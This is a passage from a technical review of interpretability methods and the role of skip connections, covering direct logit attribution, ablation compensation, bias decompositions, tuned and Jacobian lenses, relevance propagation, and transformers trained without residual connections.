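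To find out how the swap affected the output, Guo and colleagues repeated it while holding late attention and MLP layers at their original outputs. This removed 82% of the effect, measured by squared error, so most of the effect had passed through those layers. Direct logit attribution ignores later layers, but that cannot fully explain why it ranked the first MLP low, because zero ablation lets later layers recompute and still ranked this MLP only ninth. Wrong information from this MLP disrupted the answer more than no information did, and neither zero ablation nor direct logit attribution tests the effect of wrong information.

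### Compensation after ablation

When researchers remove a component, the output often changes by less than the credit assigned to that component, because other components compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described compensation between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda attributed compensation partly to the final normalisation and partly to a few MLP neurons. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

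In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured where the compensation comes from. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their score was the correct name's logit minus the other name's logit. Heads that they call retrieval heads find the correct name and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit.

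If the removed retrieval heads had a combined credit of D, then

drop in the score = D − R − B − N

Here R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in the credits of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the part due to the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten retrieval heads with the highest credits caused 0.97 logits of compensation. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and changes in the other components accounted for 0.51.

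Compensation can occur even when heads are degraded rather than removed. In Pythia-410M, the team stored the weights of ten retrieval heads at low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The credit assigned to the heads fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54.

The team also compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data but differ in size. From each, they removed retrieval heads with a combined credit of roughly 0.8 logits. In a second run, they held the copy-suppression heads and some selected compensating heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal.

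| Pythia model | Credit removed | Drop in the score | Drop with selected heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that had positive credit slightly improved the score. In the three largest, it lowered the score by more than half of the removed credit. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of this difference to suppression, which lowers the score by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release.

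Holding the selected heads fixed blocked the main responses. The drop was then close to the removed credit in the 410M, 1B and 6.9B models, but twice the credit in the 2.8B model, so other components must have added to the damage there. These results all come from a single type of sentence.

A different experiment seems to show the opposite trend with size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. On repeated blocks of random tokens, this reduced the gain by 3.6% in GPT-2-large and 4.7% in GPT-2-medium, and by as much as 63.7% in other models. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and other heads may already have been performing the same function.

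These experiments leave open whether components compensate only after damage or already oppose each other in the intact network. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with a task in which four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). At each strength, they measured how much a later unit, such as a single neuron, supported the right answer. They fitted the straight line

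support = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's support when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly its support depends on the signal. A negative γ means that the unit works against the signal.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the response at intermediate strengths, depending on the model. A unit that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend rather than a straight line. The researchers had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may not hold for other units.

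If this account is right, erasure and compensation can be the same mechanism. In the example at the start of this section, block two follows one rule, subtracting any excess. This appears as a negative credit in the intact network and as compensation after block one is removed. The sum assigns the −4 to block two, although block two produces it only in response to block one.

### What the direct effect can still measure

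Defenders of direct logit attribution can reply that it measures a well-defined quantity and that nobody should mistake it for the total effect. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, applying the output matrix to a vector in the residual stream measures the vector's direct effect, but measuring its indirect effects requires interventions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) even presents direct effects as the clearest picture of a component's role in the network's algorithm, and isolates them by blocking gradients through all other components.

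Credits also add up, which total effects generally do not. In the two-block example, removing block one leaves the logit at 1, and removing block two raises it to 5. Adding these two changes gives a predicted logit of 5 when both blocks are removed, but the actual logit is 1. The credits of 4 and −4 sum to zero, which correctly predicts that removing both blocks leaves the logit at 1.

Researchers can measure the remaining effects with path-specific interventions, which change a component's output only where a chosen later component reads it. Janiak and colleagues used one to show that the erasing heads respond to L0H2. Gupta and colleagues used another on the heads that compensate for lost retrieval. These heads responded when the researchers removed the retrieval heads completely, but hardly at all when they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the compensating heads' input. The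 response therefore seems to depend on other components in between, which the researchers could not have learned from the credits alone.

Even on this reply, a credit does not measure a component's importance. L0H2 had high credits, but other heads largely cancelled them. The first MLP in GPT-2 small had a low credit, but swapping its output disrupted the answer more than swapping any other layer's output. Researchers who rank components by credit therefore need interventions to support the ranking.

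The reply also gives the skip connection a smaller role than the unrolled sum suggests. The skip connection gives each component a direct path to the output, but a component can also act through later components, and the sum does not show which route matters more.

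## The view that derivative-based methods work with or without skip connections

If later components can cancel or transform what an earlier one adds, a method that follows only the direct path will miss part of the earlier component's effect. The derivative of the output with respect to a state accounts for every path, because it measures how much the output would change if the state changed slightly and all later layers recomputed. On this view, derivatives carry over between architectures because any differentiable network has them, with or without skip connections.

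The best argument for the view is that derivatives adjust when the coordinates change. The two-layer plain network whose hidden units we swapped had states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and its readout was (1, 0). Its second layer turns (c, d) into (c − d, 2d), so the layer's derivative J is a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). Multiplying the middle state (3, 1) by J gives the final state (2, 2), and applying the readout to that gives the correct logit of 2. After the swap, the middle state is (1, 3) and J has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 0), but the product is still (2, 2). Applying the readout directly to the middle state would give 3 before the swap and 1 after it.

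The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates Q in a single layer. The state h becomes Qh, the chain rule turns the derivative into JQ⁻¹, and

(JQ⁻¹)(Qh) = Jh

In a residual network, skip connections keep the credits valid by making every layer use the same coordinates. A derivative converts one layer's coordinates to another's, so derivative-based methods work even when layers differ in coordinates or width.

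In this example J also gives the exact final state, because layer two is linear. The derivative of a nonlinear layer depends on the input, which causes most of the view's difficulties.

### Input and bias terms in a plain ReLU network

Plain networks of ReLU layers have an exact additive decomposition of their own. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies the ReLU. For a given input, every ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. If we hold this on-off pattern fixed, the whole network is linear, and multiplying it out gives one term for the input and one for each layer's biases. With two layers,

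y = w₂M₁W₁x + w₂M₁b₁ + b₂

where M₁ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active hidden unit and a zero for each inactive one. The factor in front of x is the derivative of the output with respect to x, and the factor in front of b₁ is the derivative with respect to b₁. For n layers, the output is therefore

y = (∂y/∂x) x + (∂y/∂b₁) b₁ + … + (∂y/∂bₙ) bₙ

Suppose x = 2, W₁ = (1, −1), b₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (2, 5) and b₂ = 1. The two hidden units receive 2 + 1 = 3 and −2 + 0 = −2, so the ReLU outputs 3 and 0. The network's output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 + 1 = 7. Only the first hidden unit is active, so the input contributes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, the first layer's biases contribute 2 × 1 = 2, and the last bias contributes 1.

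Swapping the hidden units changes W₁ to (−1, 1), b₁ to (0, 1) and w₂ to (5, 2). The active unit keeps its weights and bias, so the split is still 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying a hidden unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten doesn't change the split either. So the bias decomposition passes the test that differences between successive states of a plain network failed.

However, it fails a different test, because the input's contribution depends on where we measure the input from. Suppose we measure the input from 2 instead of 0, so that x becomes 0, and change the first biases to (3, −2) to compensate. The hidden units still receive 3 and −2, so the network gives the same output, but the input's contribution falls to zero.

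| Term | Original network | Hidden units swapped | Input shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| First layer's biases | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Last bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The split between the input and the first biases therefore depends on which input counts as zero. For photographs, preprocessing determines whether zero stands for black or for the average colour.

The terms also differ from direct logit attribution because they credit a layer only for its biases, not its weights. If b₁ were (0, 0), the output would be 5 and the first layer's term would be zero, even though 4 of the 5 reaches the output through that layer.

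Multiplying a hidden unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation comes closer to crediting the component. The first hidden unit gets 2 × 3 = 6, which is exactly how much the output falls if we set the unit to zero. But credits overlap between layers. The 6 includes the 4 that came from the input, so adding them gives 10, which is more than the whole output. In a plain network, derivatives can give credits for the units in one layer, or for the input and all the biases, but not a sum with a separate term for each layer's output.

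### Bias terms in image classifiers

In an early application of the bias decomposition, *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) analysed VGG-19, a convolutional network without skip connections. The paper averaged the terms for the highest-scoring category over 100 ImageNet photographs. Most of the score came from the biases of the first two layers, whose contributions varied widely between images, and of the last three convolutional layers. In versions of VGG trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from the training data, the contributions shifted to deeper layers, with one main peak just before the final, fully connected layers.

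Changing the zero point can shift credit only between the input and the first layer's term. The late peak doesn't depend on where the zero point is set, but part of the early peak does.

The researchers also calculated the combined share of all bias terms for several architectures, including VGG-19 (85.5%) and ResNet-152, which has skip connections (81.1%). The split into input and biases can therefore be computed for both kinds of network. Comparing the two percentages gives little evidence about the effect of skip connections, since the networks also differ in depth and normalisation, and both percentages depend on the zero point of the input.

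Navarrete Michelini and colleagues sent the bias terms back to the pixels to see which parts of an image mattered. The resulting maps were hard to interpret because the largest values were not always on the object and neighbouring pixels often had opposite signs. The object became visible only when they assigned each pixel to the category for which its contribution was highest. They did not remove layers or biases to check that the large terms mattered most.

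The same approach extends to other nonlinear operations if researchers hold more quantities fixed, such as the mean and standard deviation in a normalisation layer. According to *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), a language model's output for a given input becomes almost exactly linear if researchers block gradients through the normalisation, the softmax in attention and the gating in the MLPs. But the result is no longer the ordinary derivative. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant, doubling a vector does not change the output of RMSNorm, so the ordinary derivative in that vector's direction is zero. With the divisor held fixed, it is not. The frozen and ordinary derivatives are the same for ReLU layers, but they differ in a transformer, so researchers have to choose between them.

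### The tuned lens

Lenses apply the idea of converting coordinates to whole states. The logit lens reads an intermediate state without any conversion, and Belrose and colleagues measured how far this distorts its readings on GPT-Neo-2.7B. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once using the logit lens at a given layer and once using the model's actual output, and compared the two averages using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. The same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. The logit lens is therefore biased towards some tokens regardless of the text, and a change in its reading from one layer to the next may reflect a change in this bias.

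The tuned lens corrects the state before the readout:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own vector b and its own matrix A, which converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The logit lens substitutes zero for all later updates, and b replaces that zero, so it can supply the updates' average. Researchers leave the model unchanged and train A and b on ordinary text so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, this greatly reduced the bias.

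Training A and b uses derivatives of the lens's error, but the finished lens contains no derivative of the network. This section includes the lens because, like derivative-based methods, it doesn't require layers to share a basis. If a layer's coordinates were changed by Q, retraining could replace A with AQ⁻¹ and recover the same readings. For a plain network whose layers differ in width, A could be rectangular.

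There is some evidence that such conversions can work between states with no common coordinates. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier studies that joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, independently trained one. An affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, was enough to connect them with little loss of performance.

The tuned lens still benefits from skip connections in practice. Training takes only 250 steps and starts with A as the identity matrix, so the lens begins as a logit lens. The identity matrix is a sensible starting point if neighbouring layers use similar coordinates. They mostly did in Pythia 12B, where a lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in error. The increase was larger between layers whose states had less similar statistics (the rank correlation was −0.78). Without skip connections,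 there would be no particular reason to start from the identity matrix, and a lens trained on one layer might be useless on the next.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with an average derivative. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another. To build the lens for layer l, they

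1. run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its training text;
2. calculate the derivative of the final state at each position with respect to the state of layer l at the same position and at every earlier one;
3. average all these matrices into a single matrix Jₗ.

To read a state h from layer l, they multiply it by Jₗ and apply the usual readout:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W N(Jₗh))

where N is the final normalisation and W the output matrix. The lens thus replaces all later layers with one matrix. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, it becomes the logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. It does not need a shared basis because a change of coordinates in layer l changes every derivative in the average in the same way, from J to JQ⁻¹.

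Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts because the derivative on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with its particular use of the concept in that context. They include later positions because a state can affect words the model produces later. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

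The lens's readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they switched to the predicted next token. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, unless researchers extend it.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the average derivative to the linear readout that a least-squares fit would find. If the states follow a normal distribution, the two are equal by Stein's lemma, but otherwise they can differ. This helps explain why an average derivative can give useful readings even though it describes the effect of small changes and the lens applies it to the whole state.

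### Readings that are wrong or unused

An average derivative can be wrong for every input. Suppose the state is a single number and the next layer returns its ReLU. If the state is positive for half of the prompts and negative for the rest, the derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. For a state of 4, the lens gives 2 instead of 4, and for a state of −2, it gives −1 instead of 0.

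Skip connections can reduce this problem because they always contribute the identity to a block's derivative, and averaging does not cancel that part. Suppose a plain layer returns the absolute value of its input, |h|, so that its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. If both are equally common, the average is zero and the lens shows nothing. A residual block that adds |h| to its input has derivatives of 2 and 0, which average to 1. Both networks have derivatives, but the average may be less informative for the plain one. The tests by Gurnee and colleagues do not settle this because they are on transformers, which have skip connections.

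Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a failure in Gemma-3-4B-it that they attribute to averaging. They gave the model prompts such as "Q: France / A:", where the correct answer is the country's capital. In the state at "France", they replaced the Jacobian lens's direction for France with its direction for Japan. At the best layer, such replacements made the model answer with the second country's capital (here, "Tokyo") for 73% of country pairs, while a random change of the same size never did.

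According to their table, the same kind of swap succeeded at its best layer for 0% of pairs on an antonym task and 1% on English-to-French translation. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked 80% and 88% of the time, respectively, so the state contained the information. The lens ranked country names first or second at their own position from layer 1 on, but at layer 4 it ranked the antonym and translation words around 200th. Words with more dictionary senses had worse ranks. The researchers suggest that the average keeps a word's consistent effects, and that a word with many senses has no consistent effect until the context selects one sense.

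The prompts used to build a Jacobian lens also affect its readings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes a question in Chinese about the capital of the United Kingdom. For the same hidden state, a lens built from English text gave "London", while one built from Chinese text gave the Chinese name, 伦敦. A reading in English is therefore not good evidence that the model is working in English.

Trained lenses can also supply information that the model does not use. Suppose a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first finding Texas and then Austin. A tuned lens learns only to predict the final answer, so it might learn to turn a hidden state that contains "Dallas" directly into "Austin" before the model has made that step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a similar objection from Gurnee and colleagues, who say that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead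 to the answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

Belrose and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training the lens to match the model's own predictions instead of the correct next tokens, so that training does not reward the lens for predicting better than the model. They also removed from the model's states the directions that most affected the lens's output. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses, but it does not show that the model uses them at the layer where the lens produces an answer.

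The Jacobian lens can also reveal information at a position where the model does not use it, as Zahedi and colleagues found with questions like the one about Dallas. The intermediate place, such as Texas, was readable both at the city's name and at the position where the model gives its answer. Changing it at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the answer position.

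Another experiment by Zahedi and colleagues shows how the direct path differs from an average derivative. They tried to make the model say a word by adding that word's direction, scaled to the length of the state, to the state at the last token. With the logit lens's direction, the word became the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task. With the Jacobian lens's direction, this happened only from layers 22 to 30 onward. Zahedi and colleagues explain that skip connections carry the first direction to the output almost unchanged, while the second represents what later layers usually turn into the word. The change was also as large as the state itself, and a derivative is reliable only for small changes. A plain network has no skip connection to carry the logit lens's direction past the later layers, so there would be little reason to expect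 adding it at early layers to work.

### Relevance propagation in residual networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, had to make the opposite transfer, from plain networks to residual ones. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually an activation times a weight, unit i receives

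Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which researchers call conservation. For ReLU layers without biases, this basic rule gives each unit a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Many versions modify the rule because dividing by a sum close to zero can produce very large values.

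The rule describes two consecutive layers, but a skip connection joins layers that are further apart. Where it rejoins the block, a researcher has to decide how much relevance to send each way. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compare an equal split with one in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two values:

share of the skip connection = |s| / (|s| + |m|)

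where s is the value from the skip connection and m the value from the block.

Suppose the skip connection carries 3, the block adds −1, and the sum of 2 has relevance 2. The equal split gives 1 to each. The proportional split gives 1.5 to the skip connection and 0.5 to the block. An additive decomposition gives 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the block. All three conserve the total, but the equal and proportional splits give positive credit to a block that lowered the value, so we can't judge whether a split is right from conservation alone.

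Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50 by adding or deleting pixels in order of relevance and recording the probability of the correct category. With a good relevance map, the probability should rise quickly as pixels are added and fall quickly as they are deleted. The combined score on ImageNet was 54.5% for the new method, 1.1% for their implementation of the earlier relevance propagation method, and 37.1% for Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method.

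The proportional split probably accounts for only a minor part of this improvement. Replacing it with an equal split lowered the score only to 51.7%, and sending no relevance through skip connections that leave the state unchanged lowered it to 51.0%. A separate step that rounds the relevance values to a few levels had a much larger effect, since removing it lowered the score from 51.0% to 37.6%, barely above Grad-CAM's. The researchers also acknowledge that the original rule can handle skip connections that leave the state unchanged, and that the difficulty lies with those that change its size.

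In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) divide by the number of inputs to avoid dividing by small sums, so their method conserves total relevance only up to a constant factor. In a residual block, this factor can differ between the skip connection and the layers it bypasses. Adding the relevance from the two routes then gives one too much weight and produces visible artefacts in the image. Nyiri and Gibaru remove these artefacts by rescaling each route so that its total relevance is the same at both ends of the block. They acknowledge that this brings back the division by potentially small values that the method was meant to avoid. The basic rule also gave poor maps on VGG16, which has no skip connections.

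### Blocking gradients to isolate direct effects

An ordinary derivative combines the direct path with all the indirect ones. In a residual network, researchers can separate them by choosing where gradients may flow. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input. The credit from a source subcomponent to a later target is

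credit = (∂a_target / ∂a_source)* × a_source × g_source

Here a is a subcomponent's activation, and g, between 0 and 1, estimates how necessary the source is on the prompt. The star means that the calculation treats all other subcomponents as constants, so the derivative excludes any effect that passes through them and leaves only the direct effect.

In the toy network that we used to compare direct and total effects, the state starts at 1, block one adds 2, and block two subtracts half of its input. The ordinary derivative of the final state with respect to block one's output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the output of 2 gives 1, which is the total effect. If we block the gradient through block two, the derivative is 1 and the product is 2, which is the direct effect.

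In the language model, direct effects could skip several layers. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. A subcomponent in the last attention layer received the largest positive credit for this prediction, and removing it changed the top prediction to "his". The researchers traced that pathway backwards and found a direct link from the first layer's MLP to the last layer's attention, skipping the two layers in between. They warn that such credits are only local. For instance, if an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, the derivative with respect to that weight's inputs can be close to zero even though a larger change would matter.

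Parameter decomposition is said to be applicable to any architecture. That may be true of splitting the weights, but links that bypass layers need a skip connection. In the toy network without skip connections, layer one outputs 3 and layer two halves it. Multiplying layer one's output by the ordinary derivative gives its total effect, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Blocking the gradient through layer two reduces this result to zero, because layer one has no other path to the output.

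## Whether removing the skip connection changes the network or only its notation

Any layer F whose output is as long as its input satisfies

F(x) = x + (F(x) − x)

Every such plain layer can therefore be written as a residual block with f(x) = F(x) − x. In the relabelling example, credits based on this rewriting changed with the numbering of the hidden units, which is one reason to distrust them. Another test is whether a block of the network could compute F(x) − x. If F is an MLP and F(x) − x is always an MLP of the same kind and width, then a plain network is a residual network with different weights, and the two forms differ only in notation.

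### What an MLP can absorb

Mijoski and Karbevski ask whether an MLP without a skip connection can compute the output of a residual block, x + MLP(x), for every input, using the same number of hidden units. If it can, it has absorbed the skip connection. The answer depends on the type of hidden unit.

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through a function g:

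unit = g(a · x) × (b · x)

SwiGLU, GeGLU and ReGLU use SiLU, GELU and ReLU for g. SiLU and GELU are smooth and equal zero at zero, so for small inputs they are roughly proportional to their input. Each unit then multiplies two quantities that both shrink in proportion to x, so halving a small input cuts the unit's output to about a quarter but only halves what the skip connection carries.

This is enough for a proof. If one gated MLP could absorb the skip connection of another, then

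x = MLP₁(x) − MLP₂(x)

for every x. The right-hand side shrinks with the square of the length of x. Dividing both sides by that length and letting x approach zero leaves a vector of length 1 on the left and zero on the right, which is impossible.

For ReGLU and for squared ReLU, an ungated function, the proof is even shorter. Doubling the input of such an MLP multiplies its output by exactly four. If x + MLP₂(x) = MLP₁(x) holds at both x and 2x, then

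2x + 4 MLP₂(x) = 4 MLP₁(x) = 4x + 4 MLP₂(x)

so 2x = 4x, which is true only at zero.

Extra width does not help, because neither proof depends on the number of hidden units. Extra depth does not help either, because at zero the derivative of a stack of residual blocks of these kinds is the identity matrix, while the derivative of a stack of plain ones is zero. The proofs also work with −x in place of x, so if F is one of these MLPs, F(x) − x is never an MLP of the same kind.

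Ordinary ReLU and GELU units behave differently because they satisfy

ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z

Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights therefore changes its output by a linear amount. Sometimes these changes add up to exactly x, and the MLP absorbs the skip connection. With a state of one number, for instance,

x − ReLU(x) = −ReLU(−x)

A residual block with one hidden unit that computes x − ReLU(x) gives the same output as a plain layer with one hidden unit that computes −ReLU(−x). But if the block subtracts only half of ReLU(x), its output has slope 0.5 for positive inputs and 1 for negative ones. A single ReLU unit without a bias can't produce that, because its output is flat on one side of zero.

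For a state of d numbers, the weights of the reversed units must satisfy d² equations at once. The set of weights that do so has measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the equations with probability zero. A wider MLP has more sets of units that could be reversed, but each set must still satisfy d² equations.

Extra units do help in a plain ReLU or GELU layer, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Two units of opposite sign can carry the state forward, so the block that subtracted half of ReLU(x) becomes

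x − 0.5 ReLU(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Mijoski and Karbevski prove that d extra hidden units, where d is the number of entries in the state, are enough for an MLP to absorb the skip connection for almost all weights, and that d − 1 are not. MLPs commonly have 4d hidden units, in which case d extra units is a 25% increase.

They conclude that, at equal width, the additive form is a property of the function, not only of its notation. This is a strong result, but it covers only MLPs without biases, leaves out attention, and requires exact equality for every input. A plain block could fail that requirement and still closely match the residual block on the states that occur in the network. Plain networks can generally approximate the same functions as residual ones if they have enough hidden layers and those layers are wider than the input.

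The proof for gated units also relies on inputs near zero, which the MLPs of a pre-norm transformer rarely receive because normalisation rescales their input. In such a transformer, a plain block F(N(x)) cannot exactly equal the residual block x + f(N(x)), because doubling the state x leaves its normalised version N(x) unchanged. The plain block's output therefore stays the same, while the residual block's output grows by x.

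Even when every block of a ReLU network absorbs its skip connection, using d extra units, attribution can differ between the plain and residual networks. The plain network passes through the same states as the residual one, so the differences between successive states give the same credits. But in the plain network, one can renumber the coordinates of the state between any two layers, as in the relabelling example, which changes the credits but not the output.

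### Skip connections around linear operations

When a skip connection bypasses a purely linear operation, it really is a matter of notation. If the block multiplies its input by a matrix K, then

x + Kx = (I + K)x

and a single matrix does the work of both paths. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this in *RepVGG*, a convolutional network that has skip connections during training but not afterwards. In training, each layer adds up a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and, where the sizes match, a skip connection, then applies a ReLU to the sum. Once training ends, batch normalisation is a fixed linear rescaling plus a constant, so the researchers can fold all the paths into one 3×3 convolution. In that convolution's kernel, the skip connection is a 1 at the centre that links each channel to itself.

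Folding the skip connection into the convolution leaves the output unchanged but changes how much of it is attributed to each component. Suppose the state is 3 and the convolution multiplies it by 0.5. In the training form, the skip connection carries 3 and the convolution adds 1.5. In the folded form, one convolution multiplies 3 by 1.5 and produces the whole 4.5. The number 1.5 could equally come from 1 + 0.5 or from 0.7 + 0.8, so the original split can't be recovered from the folded network.

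In a standard residual block, by contrast, the skip connection bypasses an operation that contains a nonlinear function. The absorption theorem shows that this function makes folding impossible for most current MLPs.

### Deleting and reordering layers

In 2016, Veit and colleagues in effect tested the rewriting directly. They deleted single layers from trained networks without retraining, passing each deleted layer's input straight to the next layer. This sets f(x) to zero in a residual network and F(x) − x to zero in a plain one, so the experiment removes the same term from both.

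The plain network was a 15-layer VGG with 128 channels in every layer, so any layer could be deleted without a mismatch in size. The residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks. On CIFAR-10, deleting any VGG layer reduced performance to chance, an error of about 90%. Deleting one residual block made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that change the size of the state, where the effect was modest. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, the error was only around 20%, about three times what He and colleagues had reported for an intact network of the same depth.

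The researchers also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks in the residual network, and the error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. They report no such test on VGG.

The deletions show that one can't remove F(x) − x from a plain network and leave the rest intact, but the deleted layer's own computation may not have been essential. The next VGG layer was trained on the coordinates that the deleted layer produced, so it would fail on unfamiliar ones even if they contained all the necessary information. Deleting one of VGG's 15 layers also removes a larger share of the network than deleting one of the residual network's 54 blocks.

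For the residual network, the deletion results support the idea that blocks make separate additions to a shared state. However, the study measured total effects on classification error and did not compute attributions. Deleting a block with a large attribution could still leave the error unchanged, either because later blocks compensate or because the correct category scores far above the others.

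### Transformers trained without skip connections

Testing this on transformers requires a trained transformer without skip connections, which was hard to produce until recently. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that removing the skip connections from a standard transformer made it untrainable, with the training loss stuck at about 7.5. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues found in *Always Skip Attention* (2025) that most of the difficulty in vision transformers comes from attention. Self-attention failed to train without its skip connection, while other parts of the network still performed reasonably well without theirs.

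*Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of training networks without skip connections to the derivatives that training uses. If a layer's derivative stretches some directions far more than others, it is poorly conditioned, and training makes slow progress in the weak directions. For example, if a layer scales one direction by 0.5 and another by 0.01, the ratio is 50. A skip connection adds 1 to both numbers, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5. These ratios can multiply from layer to layer, so the problem is worst in deep networks without skip connections.

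Their remedy is to choose better starting weights. At the start of training, each token attends mostly to itself, and the product of the matrices that read and write the attended information is a scaled orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally. With these weights and a second-order optimiser, which adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss, vision transformers without skip connections trained about as fast as those with them and reached comparable accuracy. After self-supervised training, the transformers without skip connections did better on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image.

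So transformers can learn without skip connections. But multiplying by the random orthogonal matrices in these starting weights rotates the state, which preserves its information but changes its coordinates. The logit lens would therefore probably fail on these networks at the start of training. It is unknown whether training later aligns the coordinates.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 24-layer language models, all trained on the same web text for 50,000 steps. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, the plain model averaged 43.5%, against 45.2% for a residual model trained with the same optimiser. The gap is small, but on several of the tests every model scored close to chance, so the average is a weak measure of how similar the models are.

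Their measurements of the internal states are more relevant to decomposition. In the residual models, a few entries grew far larger than the rest, while the plain model's entries stayed close to a bell curve. In the researchers' explanation, a plain layer makes each new entry from a weighted sum of many old ones, so extremes average out, whereas a skip connection copies each entry to the same place in the next state, where an extreme value can persist. This fits the claim that skip connections preserve coordinates across depth, although the researchers used the result to compress models, not to interpret them. With six-bit activations and eight-bit weights, the plain model averaged 41.4% and the residual one 34.8%.

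### Removing only some of the skip connections

In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) separately removed the skip connections around attention and around the MLPs in small language models. He trained the models from scratch on Shakespeare (10 million parameters, 6 blocks) or web text (124 million parameters, 12 blocks). The table shows the validation loss (lower is better) and the number of separate terms in the final state for each design.

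| Skip connections kept | Terms in the final state | Loss, 10M model | Loss, 124M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 13 (10M) or 25 (124M) | 1.499 | 4.577 |
| Around attention only | 1 | 1.580 | 6.037 |
| Around the MLP only | 2 | 3.350 | 7.569 |
| Neither | 1 | 3.356 | 7.584 |

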